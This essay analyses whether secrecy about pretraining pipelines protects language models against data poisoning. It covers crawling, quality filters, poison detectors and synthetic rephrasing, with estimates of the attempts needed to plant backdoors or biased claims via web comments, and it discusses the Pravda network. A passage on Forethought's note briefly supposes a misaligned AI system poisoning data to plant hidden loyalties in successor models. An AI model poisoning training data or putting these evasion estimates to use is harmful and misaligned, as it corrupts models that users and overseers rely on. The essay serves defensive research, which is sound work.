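Ai2 also set a different threshold for each topic. It ran mixing experiments to determine how many tokens each topic should supply, then looked for a rule that would produce that number while repeating no page more than seven times. If the mixture needs 100 billion tokens on a topic and the pool holds 200 billion, Ai2 has to discard more than half of the pool, because it also repeats the best pages. If the pool holds only 50 billion, Ai2 can keep nearly everything. The cut of the lowest-scoring 40 per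 cent mentioned earlier comes from an example that Ettinger and colleagues plot, and the real curves vary between topics. Because the thresholds depend partly on the data mixture, an outsider with a copy of the classifier but no knowledge of the mixture could score a page without knowing whether the score was high enough.

Developers have a practical reason to filter each topic and type of page separately. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on pages that the FineWeb-Edu filter had chosen, and the models averaged 54.2 per cent on a set of benchmarks. The average rose to 56.2 per cent when the researchers first fixed the share of each topic and type of page, then applied the filter within each group.

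The threshold can change during a training run. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers kept the top 50 per cent of documents by educational score in one late phase of training and the top 35 per cent in the next. They applied the filters as the data was loading, so they did not have to prepare a new corpus for each phase. The builders of Nemotron-CC dropped the usual filtering rules for documents that their classifiers had already selected, and found that this gave them more text without making the resulting models worse.

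### Why most filters judge whole pages

One reason is cost. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) timed two classifiers on 100 billion tokens in *FLUX*, a paper on their company's own pipeline. A very small one that works from words and short phrases took 30 minutes, and a neural network with 110 million parameters took 1,290 minutes. At those speeds, the 8.14 trillion tokens of web text in Ai2's pool would take about 41 hours with the first and 73 days with the second. Developers can spread the work over many machines, but they still have to pay for it. Giving each page a single score with a very simple program is the cheapest option.

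Judging whole pages also suits the purpose of choosing good pages from a huge supply. However, it can reject an article because of the clutter around it, and Gowtham and colleagues built their pipeline to reduce this loss. The pipeline still rejects some whole documents with rules on quality and repetition. It then removes individual lines of clutter from the rest, and at that stage discards a document only if more than 5 per cent of its tokens were removed. On the same crawl, this left 27.2 billion tokens, compared with 23.4 billion for a version that only accepted or rejected whole documents. The *Dolma* developers used one paragraph-level rule, which removed paragraphs that did not end in punctuation.

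*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) went further and filtered individual tokens to keep medical knowledge out of a model. Filtering by token removed as much of the unwanted material as filtering by document, while removing less of the other material. This advantage grew with the amount of training. None of these projects aimed to find poison, but they show that it is practical for a developer to examine the parts of a page separately.

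Planted comments are short, so they hardly change the result when a classifier combines all the words on a page into one score. The comments in the HALFLIFE study averaged about 37 words, less than 4 per cent of a 1,000-word page. As Graf and colleagues point out, quality filters are designed to remove poor or unnatural text, not to detect text that an attacker planted.

### A test of what filter knowledge is worth

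The rewording experiment by Graf and colleagues appears to be the only direct test of how much an attacker gains from knowing a pretraining pipeline's filters. Several rounds of feedback from Dolma 3's public filters did not help their simulated attacker get significantly more comments through. Someone attacking a closed developer's pipeline would have no such feedback, so the experiment compares nearly full knowledge of the filters with none.

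The gap between the pass rates of planted and genuine comments, 5.5 and 7.2 per cent, was also small. If knowing the filters let an attacker close this gap, each attempt would be 1.3 times as likely to succeed, and the attacker would need about a quarter fewer attempts. An attacker who doesn't know what a developer crawls, and reaches only a tenth of the right pages in time, needs ten times as many attempts as one who reaches them all.

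This result is surprising because, in experiments by Suciu and colleagues, an attacker who did not know the malware detector's features nearly always failed. A plausible explanation is that the classifier scores whole pages. If the rest of the page determines the score, rewording a comment cannot change it much, however well the attacker understands the classifier. An example from Graf and colleagues fits this explanation. The page scored almost 300 times the threshold for its topic, so the wording of a single comment would be unlikely to decide whether it passed.

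Another possible explanation is that the planted comments were ordinary, fluent sentences from the start, so nothing in them would have triggered the filters and the attacker had nothing to improve. If whole-page scoring was hiding the comments, a filter that scored comments separately would catch more of them, and knowing how it worked would become valuable to an attacker. If the comments passed because fluent text scores well on quality classifiers, separate scoring would not help much. Graf and colleagues did not test separate scoring.

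The test covered only one pipeline and only short texts on other people's pages. Knowing the filters might be more useful to someone who wrote an entire page, because they would control all of the text that the classifier scored. The simulated attacker could also choose only between wordings, not between pages. At this stage, knowing the filters could at most raise the pass rate from 5.5 to 100 per cent, an 18-fold gain, and no real attacker would come close to that.

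A strict filter protects a model even if the filter is public. Gowtham and colleagues report that filters like FineWeb-Edu's often keep less than 10 per cent of the text. If a closed developer's classifier passed 10 per cent of pages at the last step, compared with 47 per cent for Dolma 3's, a planted comment's chance of inclusion would fall from 0.13 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Knowing the threshold would not change an attacker's odds unless it helped them write or place the text differently. Otherwise, secrecy would only prevent the attacker from calculating how many attempts to make.

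Outsiders can also guess much of the design. Gowtham and colleagues consider the published pipelines largely alike in structure, differing mainly in how much they discard. After applying their rules and removing duplicates, three pipelines kept 24.5, 24.8 and 27.2 billion tokens from the same crawl. The choice of text extractor mattered more. Trafilatura, which is slower and more selective, kept 35.5 billion tokens of English text, while Resiliparse kept 54.6 billion. Pipelines with similar totals may still have kept different pages, and a closed developer may have built something quite different.

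### Detectors that look for poison

A developer can also add programs that look for poison. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides defences against poisoning into those that remove suspicious examples before training, those that limit the damage during training, and those that test or repair the finished model. Most methods in the first group are anomaly detectors, which discard examples that differ too much from the rest. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) warns that stronger attacks can easily break these detectors because they assume that poison looks unusual.

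The best-known evidence for that warning comes from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested five anomaly detectors with simple classifiers, such as a spam filter. Each detector discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of examples in each class, and the classifier then learned from the rest. The existing attacks that the researchers tried all failed to get past the detectors, because they were not designed to evade such defences. The researchers then designed three attacks to evade the detectors. With poison amounting to 3 per cent of the data, the spam filter's error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

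| Program | What it measures | Threshold in a published example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Length, repetition, share of symbols | Fixed limits for every page |
| Language identifier | Probability that a page is in English | 0.65 in Dolma 3 |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to examples of good text | A separate score for each of 24 topics in Dolma 3 |
| Anomaly detector | Distance from typical examples | The most unusual 5 per cent of each class, in the experiments by Koh and colleagues |

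Attacks in these experiments therefore succeeded only when the attacker knew the defence, whereas such knowledge barely helped the simulated commenter. This is probably because a quality filter does not target poison, so an attacker has little to avoid. A detector responds to some property of the poison, and an attacker who knows which property can try to remove it. The HALFLIFE result is thus weak evidence about poison detectors, and a developer who adds one should expect secrecy to matter more than it does for quality filters.

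Hiding only the choice of detector would not have helped in Koh and colleagues' experiments. They assumed that the attacker might not know which of the five detectors the defender would use, so they designed each attack to pass all of them and measured its success by the smallest increase in errors across the five. For secrecy to help, a developer would need to use something that the attacker had not considered. Koh and colleagues recommend planning for an attacker who knows the training procedure and the clean data, even though real attackers may not. They warn that a defence tested only against simple attacks may give a false sense of security.

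Their attacks hardly affected one classifier, which told handwritten ones from sevens. Earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues explains why, with a proof that two of the detectors limit the damage any attack can do to this classifier when there is little poison. That defence would meet Kerckhoffs's standard, since it holds even if the attacker knows it in full. Nobody has an equivalent guarantee for a language model.

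Koh and colleagues' figures don't apply to pretraining, where an attacker controls far less than 3 per cent of the data and the model is much more complex. Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that poison in fine-tuning data can survive data-level defences even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works. They recommend auditing the trained model as well.

### Who moves last

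Anthropic's judgement that poisoning somewhat favours defenders rests on the order in which the two sides act. The attacker has to choose the text first and cannot revise a page once a crawler has copied it. The developer can then inspect the data, train the model and test it. Ai2 filtered pages from 2013 with a classifier that it trained more than ten years later, so nobody who planted text in 2013 could have checked it against that classifier, whatever Ai2 published afterwards.

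Filtering data after the attacker has committed to it helps a defender only if the attacker did not foresee the filter. The defender in Koh and colleagues' experiments filtered second and still lost, because the attacker knew the rules in advance. A developer could keep the advantage by keeping its filters secret or by writing a new detector after the crawl has ended. No attacker could have tested poisoned data against the new detector, and the developer could publish it after training and write another for the next model.

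The developer can also scan the data again later. Ai2's basic filtering cost about $11,300, so running a new detector over a stored corpus is cheap compared with training a model. But the poison may be very rare. Suppose an attacker had placed 250 documents among the 3.15 billion web documents in the Dolma 3 mix, or one in 12.6 million. A detector that wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of clean documents would flag more than three million. The developer could remove them all and lose only about a thousandth of the web documents. Nobody could read three million documents, though, so the developer might remove the poison without ever learning of the attack. The detector would also have to catch most of the 250, and Anthropic stresses that defences must work against a small, constant number of poisoned samples.

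Testing the finished model has a different weakness, which the order of moves does not remove, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

The main objection is that developers train one model after another, so an attacker who fails with one can adjust the text before the next. Developers also often reuse filters. Ettinger and colleagues closely followed the rules of DCLM, an earlier open pipeline, and Gowtham and colleagues used DCLM's quality classifier as one of their two. If closed developers reuse their filters in the same way, what an attacker learns from one model also applies to its successor. Planted text that stays online also has another chance of being included in the training data with each new crawl, without further work by the attacker.

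Attackers learn slowly from released models because a failed attack does not show which step stopped it. Many releases are also updates that may not involve new pretraining, in which case the attacker learns nothing new. The simulated attacker in the HALFLIFE study saw the filters' result after every attempt and still did not improve significantly. Repeated attempts therefore do not seem to seriously threaten the defender's advantage with quality filters. They could if a developer left a poison detector unchanged for years, particularly if a copy leaked and an attacker could run it without limit.

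### Restricting knowledge inside the company

Forethought, a research organisation, considers this last possibility in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a January note that it describes as rough and not very confident. The note covers a more extreme danger than comment spam, in which someone could use poisoned data to give an AI system a hidden loyalty to a person or group, and the system would then pass that loyalty on to its successors. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. The attacker might be a foreign state with advanced hacking skills, an employee, or a misaligned AI system.

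Forethought suggests that if an attacker could defeat a company's data filters through repeated attempts, the company could "silo" information about the filtering algorithm, so that only some employees know how it works. It suggests the same for audits of the company's finished models. Both proposals depend on evidence that is still missing. Forethought recommends collecting it through experiments in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to stop it. The defenders would first choose their methods and keep them unchanged. The attackers would then get increasing help, including repeated attempts against those methods, until they succeeded. If the defenders could not recover by improving their methods, they would try additional measures, such as secrecy.

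Forethought's proposal extends secrecy to people whom a developer normally trusts with the pipeline. The secrecy can't cover the people who write and maintain a filter, because they have to know how it works. It would also do nothing against an insider who added data after the filters had run. More basically, Forethought recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data, so that untracked additions become visible and auditors can return to the data later.

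A company could restrict knowledge selectively. The evidence so far suggests that it would lose little by letting its staff know how the quality filter works, at least for planted comments. Poison detectors and model audits are better candidates for secrecy, because an attacker who knows what they react to can design an attack to evade them. Forethought also suggests that defenders could use the advantage of acting last, with more computing power than the attackers, to try to train a hidden behaviour out of a model without knowing its trigger. It lists this as an open research question.

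## Not knowing how web text is rewritten before training

A planted page that passes the filters may still not reach the model in its original words, because some developers first rewrite web pages with a language model, a practice known as synthetic rephrasing. Outsiders don't know whether a closed developer does this, which pages it rewrites, or what instructions it gives the rewriting model.

### How rephrasing works

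Much of the later work builds on Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, or WRAP. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a freely available model, rewrite text from C4, a public web corpus. They limited passages to 300 tokens because rewriting longer ones often lost information. They tried four styles, which were prose a toddler could follow, good English like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. They then trained small models on equal parts originals and rewrites. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 49.4 per cent on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4 per cent for a model trained on the same originals alone.

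Maini and colleagues also checked whether the rewriter was adding knowledge. They compared the meaning of 1,000 originals and their rewrites using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A rewrite was typically closer to its original than one half of a web text was to the other half, so the rewriting changed the style but mostly kept the meaning.

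The researchers kept the original pages because the rewritten text was too clean. It contained few special characters and little of the clutter of real web pages, and models trained on it alone were much worse at predicting several kinds of ordinary text. A developer who wants a model to handle users' typing errors therefore has a reason to keep some unrewritten pages.

The computing required is another reason not to rewrite everything. Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 hours on one graphics processor to produce 85 billion tokens, roughly four times what it took to train their 1.3-billion-parameter model. At that speed, rewriting the 8.14 trillion web tokens in Ai2's pool would take 2.7 million hours. Smaller rewriting models and better software have since reduced the computing needed. *RePro* (2025) reports a rewriter up to 2.9 times as fast as the one Maini and colleagues used.

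### Which developers rewrite web text

Several open projects have published rewriting methods. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) rewrote Common Crawl pages in two styles, one like Wikipedia and one as questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared instructions, rewriting models and source texts, and used the best combination to build a 486-billion-token rewritten corpus. According to Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, Nemotron-CC refined the WRAP approach.

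Datology AI also mentions Microsoft's Phi models, which trained on both raw text and text that larger models had written from scratch. Unlike rephrasing, this kind of generation does not start from a web page, so planted text can reach the new model through the generated data only if it has already influenced the model that writes that data.

Closed developers disclose much less. *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that OpenAI presented synthetic data as a key innovation behind GPT-5, but does not give its share of the training data. The developers' EU summaries do not give this share either. The share can also change between stages of training. Ai2, for example, saved Olmo 3's rewritten text for midtraining.

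### What survives a rewrite

In the HALFLIFE study, Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives rephrasing. They took stored pages that had already passed all of Dolma 3's filters and planted in them the four types of poison from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o mini then rewrote each page, one paragraph of up to 225 words at a time, following WRAP's instruction to write like Wikipedia. They used another model or a text search to check what poison remained.

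| Planted text | Pages | What had to remain | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 310 | The repeated words | 1.0% |
| Compliance with a harmful request after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | 300 | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |
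| The same | 300 | The claim, still as a question and answer | 34.3% |

The poison in each of the first two rows survived on only three pages because a paraphrase restates a paragraph's content in new words. Random characters have no content to restate, and a nonsense trigger looks like a typing error. Repetition adds no meaning, so a tidy paraphrase leaves it out. The claim about the two companies, however, is the content of its paragraph, so a good paraphrase keeps it. Maini and colleagues kept their originals because the rewritten text was so clean, and the same cleaning removes poison made of random characters or repetition.

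The rewriter usually kept the content of the harmful requests but dropped the trigger. A page must contain both to implant the backdoor, so at most 6.7 per cent of those rewritten pages could still have done so.

The test covered one rewriter and one instruction, and the researchers did not train a model on the rewritten pages. A rewriter that turned pages into questions and answers might keep more or fewer claims. One that condensed long passages would probably lose more of them, along with more of the other content. However, developers are trying to make rewriters preserve more of the source. *RePro* trained its rewriter to be faithful to the source, which should also make it more likely to preserve a planted claim.

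Rewriting might correct some falsehoods. Maini and colleagues saw their largest gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model trained on question-and-answer rewrites alone scored 44.0 per cent, and adding the original text lowered the score to 40.6 per cent. They suggest that the rewriter was correcting misconceptions. But in a smaller comparison, Wikipedia-style rewrites alone scored 36.3 per cent, against 43.0 per cent for questions and answers. If correction were the main cause, both styles should have helped about equally. The gain may come largely from training on text that resembles the test. A rewriter can also correct only the errors it can detect, and it has no firm facts for checking a claim that one small firm is better than another.

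### When the attacker expects a rewrite

The HALFLIFE figures measure how rewriting affects poison whose author had not planned for it, so they do not show how much a developer gains by keeping the rewriting secret. How much poison rewriting removes depends mostly on whether the developer also trains on the original text. The next table combines the survival rates with the estimate that 134 of every 100,000 crawled pages carry a planted comment into the corpus.

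| What the developer does | Texts with the random-character backdoor | Texts with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on originals only | 134 | 134 |
| Trains on originals and a rewrite of each | 136 | 222 |
| Trains on rewrites only | 2 | 88 |
| Keeps good originals and rewrites pages that fail the quality filter | 136 | 232 |

Rewriting protects well against the backdoor only in the third row, where the attacker would need about 83 times as many attempts. The practice in that row also made Maini and colleagues' models worse at ordinary text. In the second row, every original is kept, so rewriting removes nothing and adds a second version of the claim in new words.

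The last row covers a use that *RePro* recommends, rewriting low-quality pages to make them usable. This could let planted text get around the quality filter. In the HALFLIFE chain, 150 of the 284 pages that reached the quality classifier failed it. If a rewriter made them all usable and claims survived as often as in the test, about 98 more texts with the claim would enter the corpus. That survival rate comes from pages that had passed the filter, so it may not hold for worse ones. A developer could also filter the rewritten pages again.

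Someone planting a backdoor who didn't know which row applies would be unsure whether the attempt had any chance. This secrecy would matter much less to someone planting a claim, because the number of texts in the last column varies by less than a factor of three. The use of rephrasing is not much of a secret either. WRAP has been public since January 2024, and anyone can run a published rewriter to see what it does to a text.

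Rewriting web text protects against poisons that rely on exact strings even if the attacker knows about it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, because the attacker still cannot make the rewriter copy out random characters. But the attacker could switch to poison that depends on meaning. Graf and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapted in this way, though they focused their own later experiments on belief manipulation because rewriting had nearly eliminated the more artificial poisons.

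### Rewriting as a deliberate defence

A developer could also choose a rewriter to remove poison. Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026). They poisoned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five types of backdoor and measured how often the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. On average, it did so in 74.6 per cent of cases without a defence and 41.0 per cent after another model had paraphrased the data. The rate fell to 30.7 per cent when the rewriter also saw similar, harmless examples for each text and had instructions to write safely.

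These backdoors survived paraphrasing much better than the triggers in the HALFLIFE test seem to have. The two studies used different poisons and measured different things. Halloran and Bhatt tested the trained model, while Graf and colleagues checked the text, and a few surviving examples may be enough to teach a model a backdoor.

Halloran and Bhatt then poisoned the data with harmful examples that had no trigger. Plain paraphrasing did not help the two Llama models. The larger one complied with 72.0 per cent of harmful requests without a defence and 73.3 per cent with paraphrasing. With the harmless examples, compliance was between 26 and 35 per cent in all four models. A rewriter can therefore remove unwanted meaning if it has something to steer towards, but an ordinary paraphrase removes only the original wording.

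Secrecy would help protect a purpose-built rewriter of this sort more than an ordinary one because, as with a poison detector, an attacker who knew its instructions and reference examples could try to get around them. Halloran and Bhatt did not test the rewriter against such an attacker or in pretraining, where it would need harmless examples on every subject on the web and might remove unusual but true claims along with the poison.

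Rewriting may not remove poison, since Draganov and colleagues found that their fine-tuning poison kept much of its effect even after a different model had paraphrased every answer. They did not test it in a pretraining corpus, where it might be much weaker because its strength depended on its share of the data and not on the number of poisoned examples.

### Poison from the rewriting model

Poison can also enter through the model that does the rewriting. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, studied whether a poisoned model passes its poison on through the text it generates. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on data that was 2 per cent poison, then had it answer ordinary questions. With existing attacks, the poison appeared in at most 1.1 per cent of the answers, mainly because people rarely ask about the poisoned subject. In collections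 totalling several million questions, no more than 0.24 per cent were related to it.

Liang and colleagues designed an attack to spread, and it did so in up to 88 per cent of the answers, although it often had a weaker effect on the first model. Ordinary poison's failure to spread therefore doesn't guarantee that other poison will fail to spread. However, this result comes from small fine-tuning runs and a model that answered questions. A rewriter works from web pages, so how often it processes text about the poisoned subject depends on those pages rather than on users' questions.

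A rewriter may also pass on a preference that readers could not find in its text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with a different model and a preference for tigers.

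This hidden transfer of preferences may not carry over to pretraining. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Pretraining updates all of a model's parameters, so if that explanation is right, rewritten web text should be much less likely to transmit a rewriter's preferences.

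Hiding which model rewrites the text would protect a developer only against someone able to influence that model. For an in-house model, this means someone who had already poisoned one of the company's earlier models or had access to its training. A developer that uses another company's model also depends on that company's data. Even Olmo 3 depends on unpublished training data in this way, because Qwen3 and GPT-4o mini wrote some of its midtraining text.

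## What an attacker can do without knowing the pipeline

An attacker who knows nothing about a closed developer's pipeline can still plant text in many places and expect some of it to enter the training corpus. Graf and colleagues calculate the number of attempts needed as *n*/*p*, where *n* is the number of documents that must reach the corpus and *p* is the inclusion probability. A simple backdoor needs about 250 documents, and their estimate of *p* for planted comments is 0.13 per cent, so the attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages. Their range of 100,000 to a million pages corresponds to probabilities between 0.25 and 0.025 per cent, so it covers the possibility that their estimate of *p* is up to about five times too high.

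### The price of a wrong guess

If attempts succeed or fail independently, chance matters little at this scale, and much less than a wrong guess about *p*, the probability that an attempt succeeds. About 11 per cent more attempts than the average needed to place 250 documents would give the attacker a 95 per cent chance of placing at least that many.

| True inclusion probability | Attempts needed for 250 documents | Documents placed by 190,000 attempts |
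|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 19,000 | about 2,500 |
| 0.13% | 190,000 | about 250 |
| 0.013% | 1.9 million | about 25 |

The attack would almost certainly fail in the last row, since even 100 documents did not reliably plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who can't tell which row applies must either plant ten times as much text as the middle row requires or accept a high risk of failure.

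Together, the unknowns covered in the previous sections could easily make the attacker's estimate wrong by more than a factor of ten. Suppose that the crawler fetches only a tenth of the chosen pages at a useful time, the last filter passes 10 per cent of pages instead of 47 per cent, and the developer samples only a quarter of the source's documents for training. The attacker would then need about 36 million attempts. If the developer also trained only on rewritten text, a backdoor made of random characters would need some 3 billion attempts, more than the average number of documents in a Common Crawl dump. A planted claim would need about 55 million, because most claims survive rewriting.

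Secrecy accounts for only part of these numbers, since knowing the filters helped by a factor of at most 1.3 in the rewording test. Knowing the crawl list and the mixture would help more if the attacker could write to sources that the developer crawls and samples heavily. Without any gain from rewording, a fully informed attacker in this example would need about 700,000 attempts, roughly a fiftieth of what an uninformed attacker needs. If the developer crawled nearly everything and sampled each source in proportion to its size, the informed attacker's advantage would shrink to the factor of 1.3 from knowing the filters.

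More ambitious attacks use a larger *n*. Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents to make agents issue a harmful command, with mixed results. If 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, planting that many would take about 38 million attempts.

Posting in volume makes a campaign easier to notice. Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone posts, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments, as Graf and colleagues recommend. They found WordPress on 85 per cent of the pages with comments that they counted, so a change to its default settings could reach most of the sites such a campaign would target. Once someone recognises the campaign, a developer can also search its stored corpus for similar text.

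But the number of attempts overstates how many comments would appear, because it includes pages without a comment section, which make up almost 97 per cent of the crawl. If the 190,000 pages were a random sample, the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Spread over thousands of sites, they might give each moderator a single comment to judge, so someone would have to compare comments across sites to notice the campaign. Graf and colleagues consider the volume well within the reach of automated posting.

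### No feedback before release

An attacker can't quickly correct a bad guess about *p*, because the first result comes only when a new model is released. Someone who planted a backdoor can then try the trigger. If the model responds as planned, the attacker knows that every step worked. If it doesn't, the attacker can't tell which step failed, and so doesn't know what to change. Planting more pages might help if the crawler missed the first ones, but it would do little if a rewriter always drops the trigger.

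It is harder to tell whether a planted claim has worked. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 and added short texts that favoured one company, such as a carmaker, over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the added texts did so in slightly more than half of cases.

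With poison at 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model's preference rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that remained after ordinary instruction tuning on clean data. With a hundredth as much poison, the shift was 11 points before tuning and 2.3 points after. A poisoner could therefore have misjudged the amount by a factor of a hundred and seen almost no difference in the finished chatbot.

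The researchers could detect such small shifts because they had trained a clean copy of each model and could read its probabilities. An attacker has no clean copy of a closed model and usually sees only its answers. Even with a clean copy, the attacker would need to ask each model several thousand questions to distinguish a shift of 2.6 points from chance. Without one, the attacker can't know whether a chatbot's answers favor a company because of the planted text or because most reviewers favor it.

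Attackers could instead get feedback by training a small model of their own. But the smallest model in this experiment kept about 40 per cent of the shift after tuning, while the largest kept less than 15 per cent. An attacker who rehearsed on a small model would be too optimistic about poisoning a large one, like the attackers in the study by Suciu and colleagues who knew only some of the malware detector's features. The decline with size may be partly due to the tuning recipe, since Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences outlasted fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

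### How much different aims require

Attackers need very different amounts of knowledge for different aims. The table starts with the aim that requires the least.

| Aim | What the attacker needs to know | Main difficulty without inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a claim | Almost nothing about the pipeline | Honest text on the same subject, and instruction tuning |
| Make a model worse overall | The approximate size of the corpus | Damage depends on the poison's share of the corpus |
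| Plant a simple backdoor | Whether the developer keeps original web text | Rewriting removes triggers and random characters |
| Plant a complex backdoor | The same, and roughly how the developer trains the model afterwards | It may take tens of thousands of documents or more |
| Compute text for a particular model | Its tokenizer and architecture, and the filters | Computed text looks abnormal |

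These attacks are ordered by how much the attacker needs to know, not by difficulty. Spreading a claim requires the least information, but its effect on a finished chatbot may be too small to matter. A simple backdoor requires more, but it can be very reliable once its documents are in the corpus.

The last aim comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way for a dataset's owner to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The method computes passages that teach a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. Merely publishing text requires almost no knowledge of a model's internals, but this method assumes that the owner knows the target's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The owner must also train a similar model on which to run the computation.

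A model with 1.4 billion parameters learned the secrets when poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005 per cent of the data. The probability of its producing them by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The attacker did not need to know the target's size. Passages computed on the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on a model with 135 million parameters than passages computed on a model of that smaller size. However, all the models shared a tokenizer and a training recipe, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not claim that the method would work with a different tokenizer.

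Hiding a tokenizer could therefore hinder this attack a good deal, but OpenAI has published some of its tokenizers, and an ordinary filter may stop the attack anyway. A publicly available quality classifier rated all the computed passages as low quality. Graf and colleagues cite the study as evidence that harmful behaviour can come from benign-looking data, but the sample that Bouaziz and colleagues printed is visibly scrambled, and they list this among the method's limitations. They suggest that later work could make such text harder to spot.

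Governments may already be influencing models without trying to get text past a training-data pipeline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders. The models gave more positive answers in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute it to government control of the media. A state that controls most of what newspapers print in a language doesn't need to know which pages a crawler visits. Outsiders who plant text on other people's sites rarely have that kind of control.

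### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign that may be aimed at AI training is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Chine Labbé of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, estimates in Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* that by 2025 the network had 370 sites and published about six million articles.

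The sites mostly republish material from elsewhere. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) names Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers among the sources. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German edition has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, and that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that 80 per cent of its sources were Telegram channels. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

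That combination of huge output and few readers led the American Sunlight Project, a research group, to suggest that the intended readers are machines. Its researchers call the practice "LLM grooming", but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* they describe the aim only as a "potential intent". If one in 24,000 of the network's articles from 2025 reached a corpus, that would be 250 documents, which is the threshold found for backdoors. Nobody knows how many documents it would take to make a model repeat a claim.

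The audits of what chatbots do with the network's claims disagree widely.

| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 false stories from the network | Chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers |
| Academic audit, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited the network |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 5 false stories linked to the network | Chatbots repeated them in half of cases |
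| NPR with NewsGuard, 2026 | 30 questions on Chinese, Iranian and Russian claims | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters |

The first row comes from Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), the second from *LLMs grooming or data voids*, and the third from Pplware's account. The rise from 33 per cent to a half is weak evidence that the problem is growing, since the later test used only five stories. In the same month, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims from the wider news more than 28 per cent of the time.

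The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. *LLMs grooming or data voids* criticises NewsGuard's first audit for using obscure prompts, for not publishing the full set, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. In the academic audit, the 34 answers that cited the network came from narrowly worded prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from the researchers' own, which they had matched to particular Pravda stories. Only four of the 34 used the network's pages to support a false claim. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they search for a subject that reliable sources have written little about, a gap known as a "data void".

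Neither side's results show much about pretraining. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually found it in a live search, and Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots. The academic audit used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, so it could not separate what a model had learned from what it had looked up. Its argument against grooming is also weaker than it seems. The researchers expected successful grooming to produce citations in answers to all kinds of prompts, but poisoned training data would probably have its strongest effect on the same neglected subjects, where few honest accounts contradict it, and a model could repeat a claim it had learned in training without citing a source.

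Attackers who target search can also check whether they succeeded, because anyone can publish a page and ask a chatbot about it as soon as a search engine has indexed it. For someone who mainly wants to influence answers about current events, this route requires less knowledge than poisoning pretraining data and shows results sooner. NPR's experiment suggests that ordinary search has the same weakness, since pages of search results left false claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. AI-generated search summaries did worse than both.

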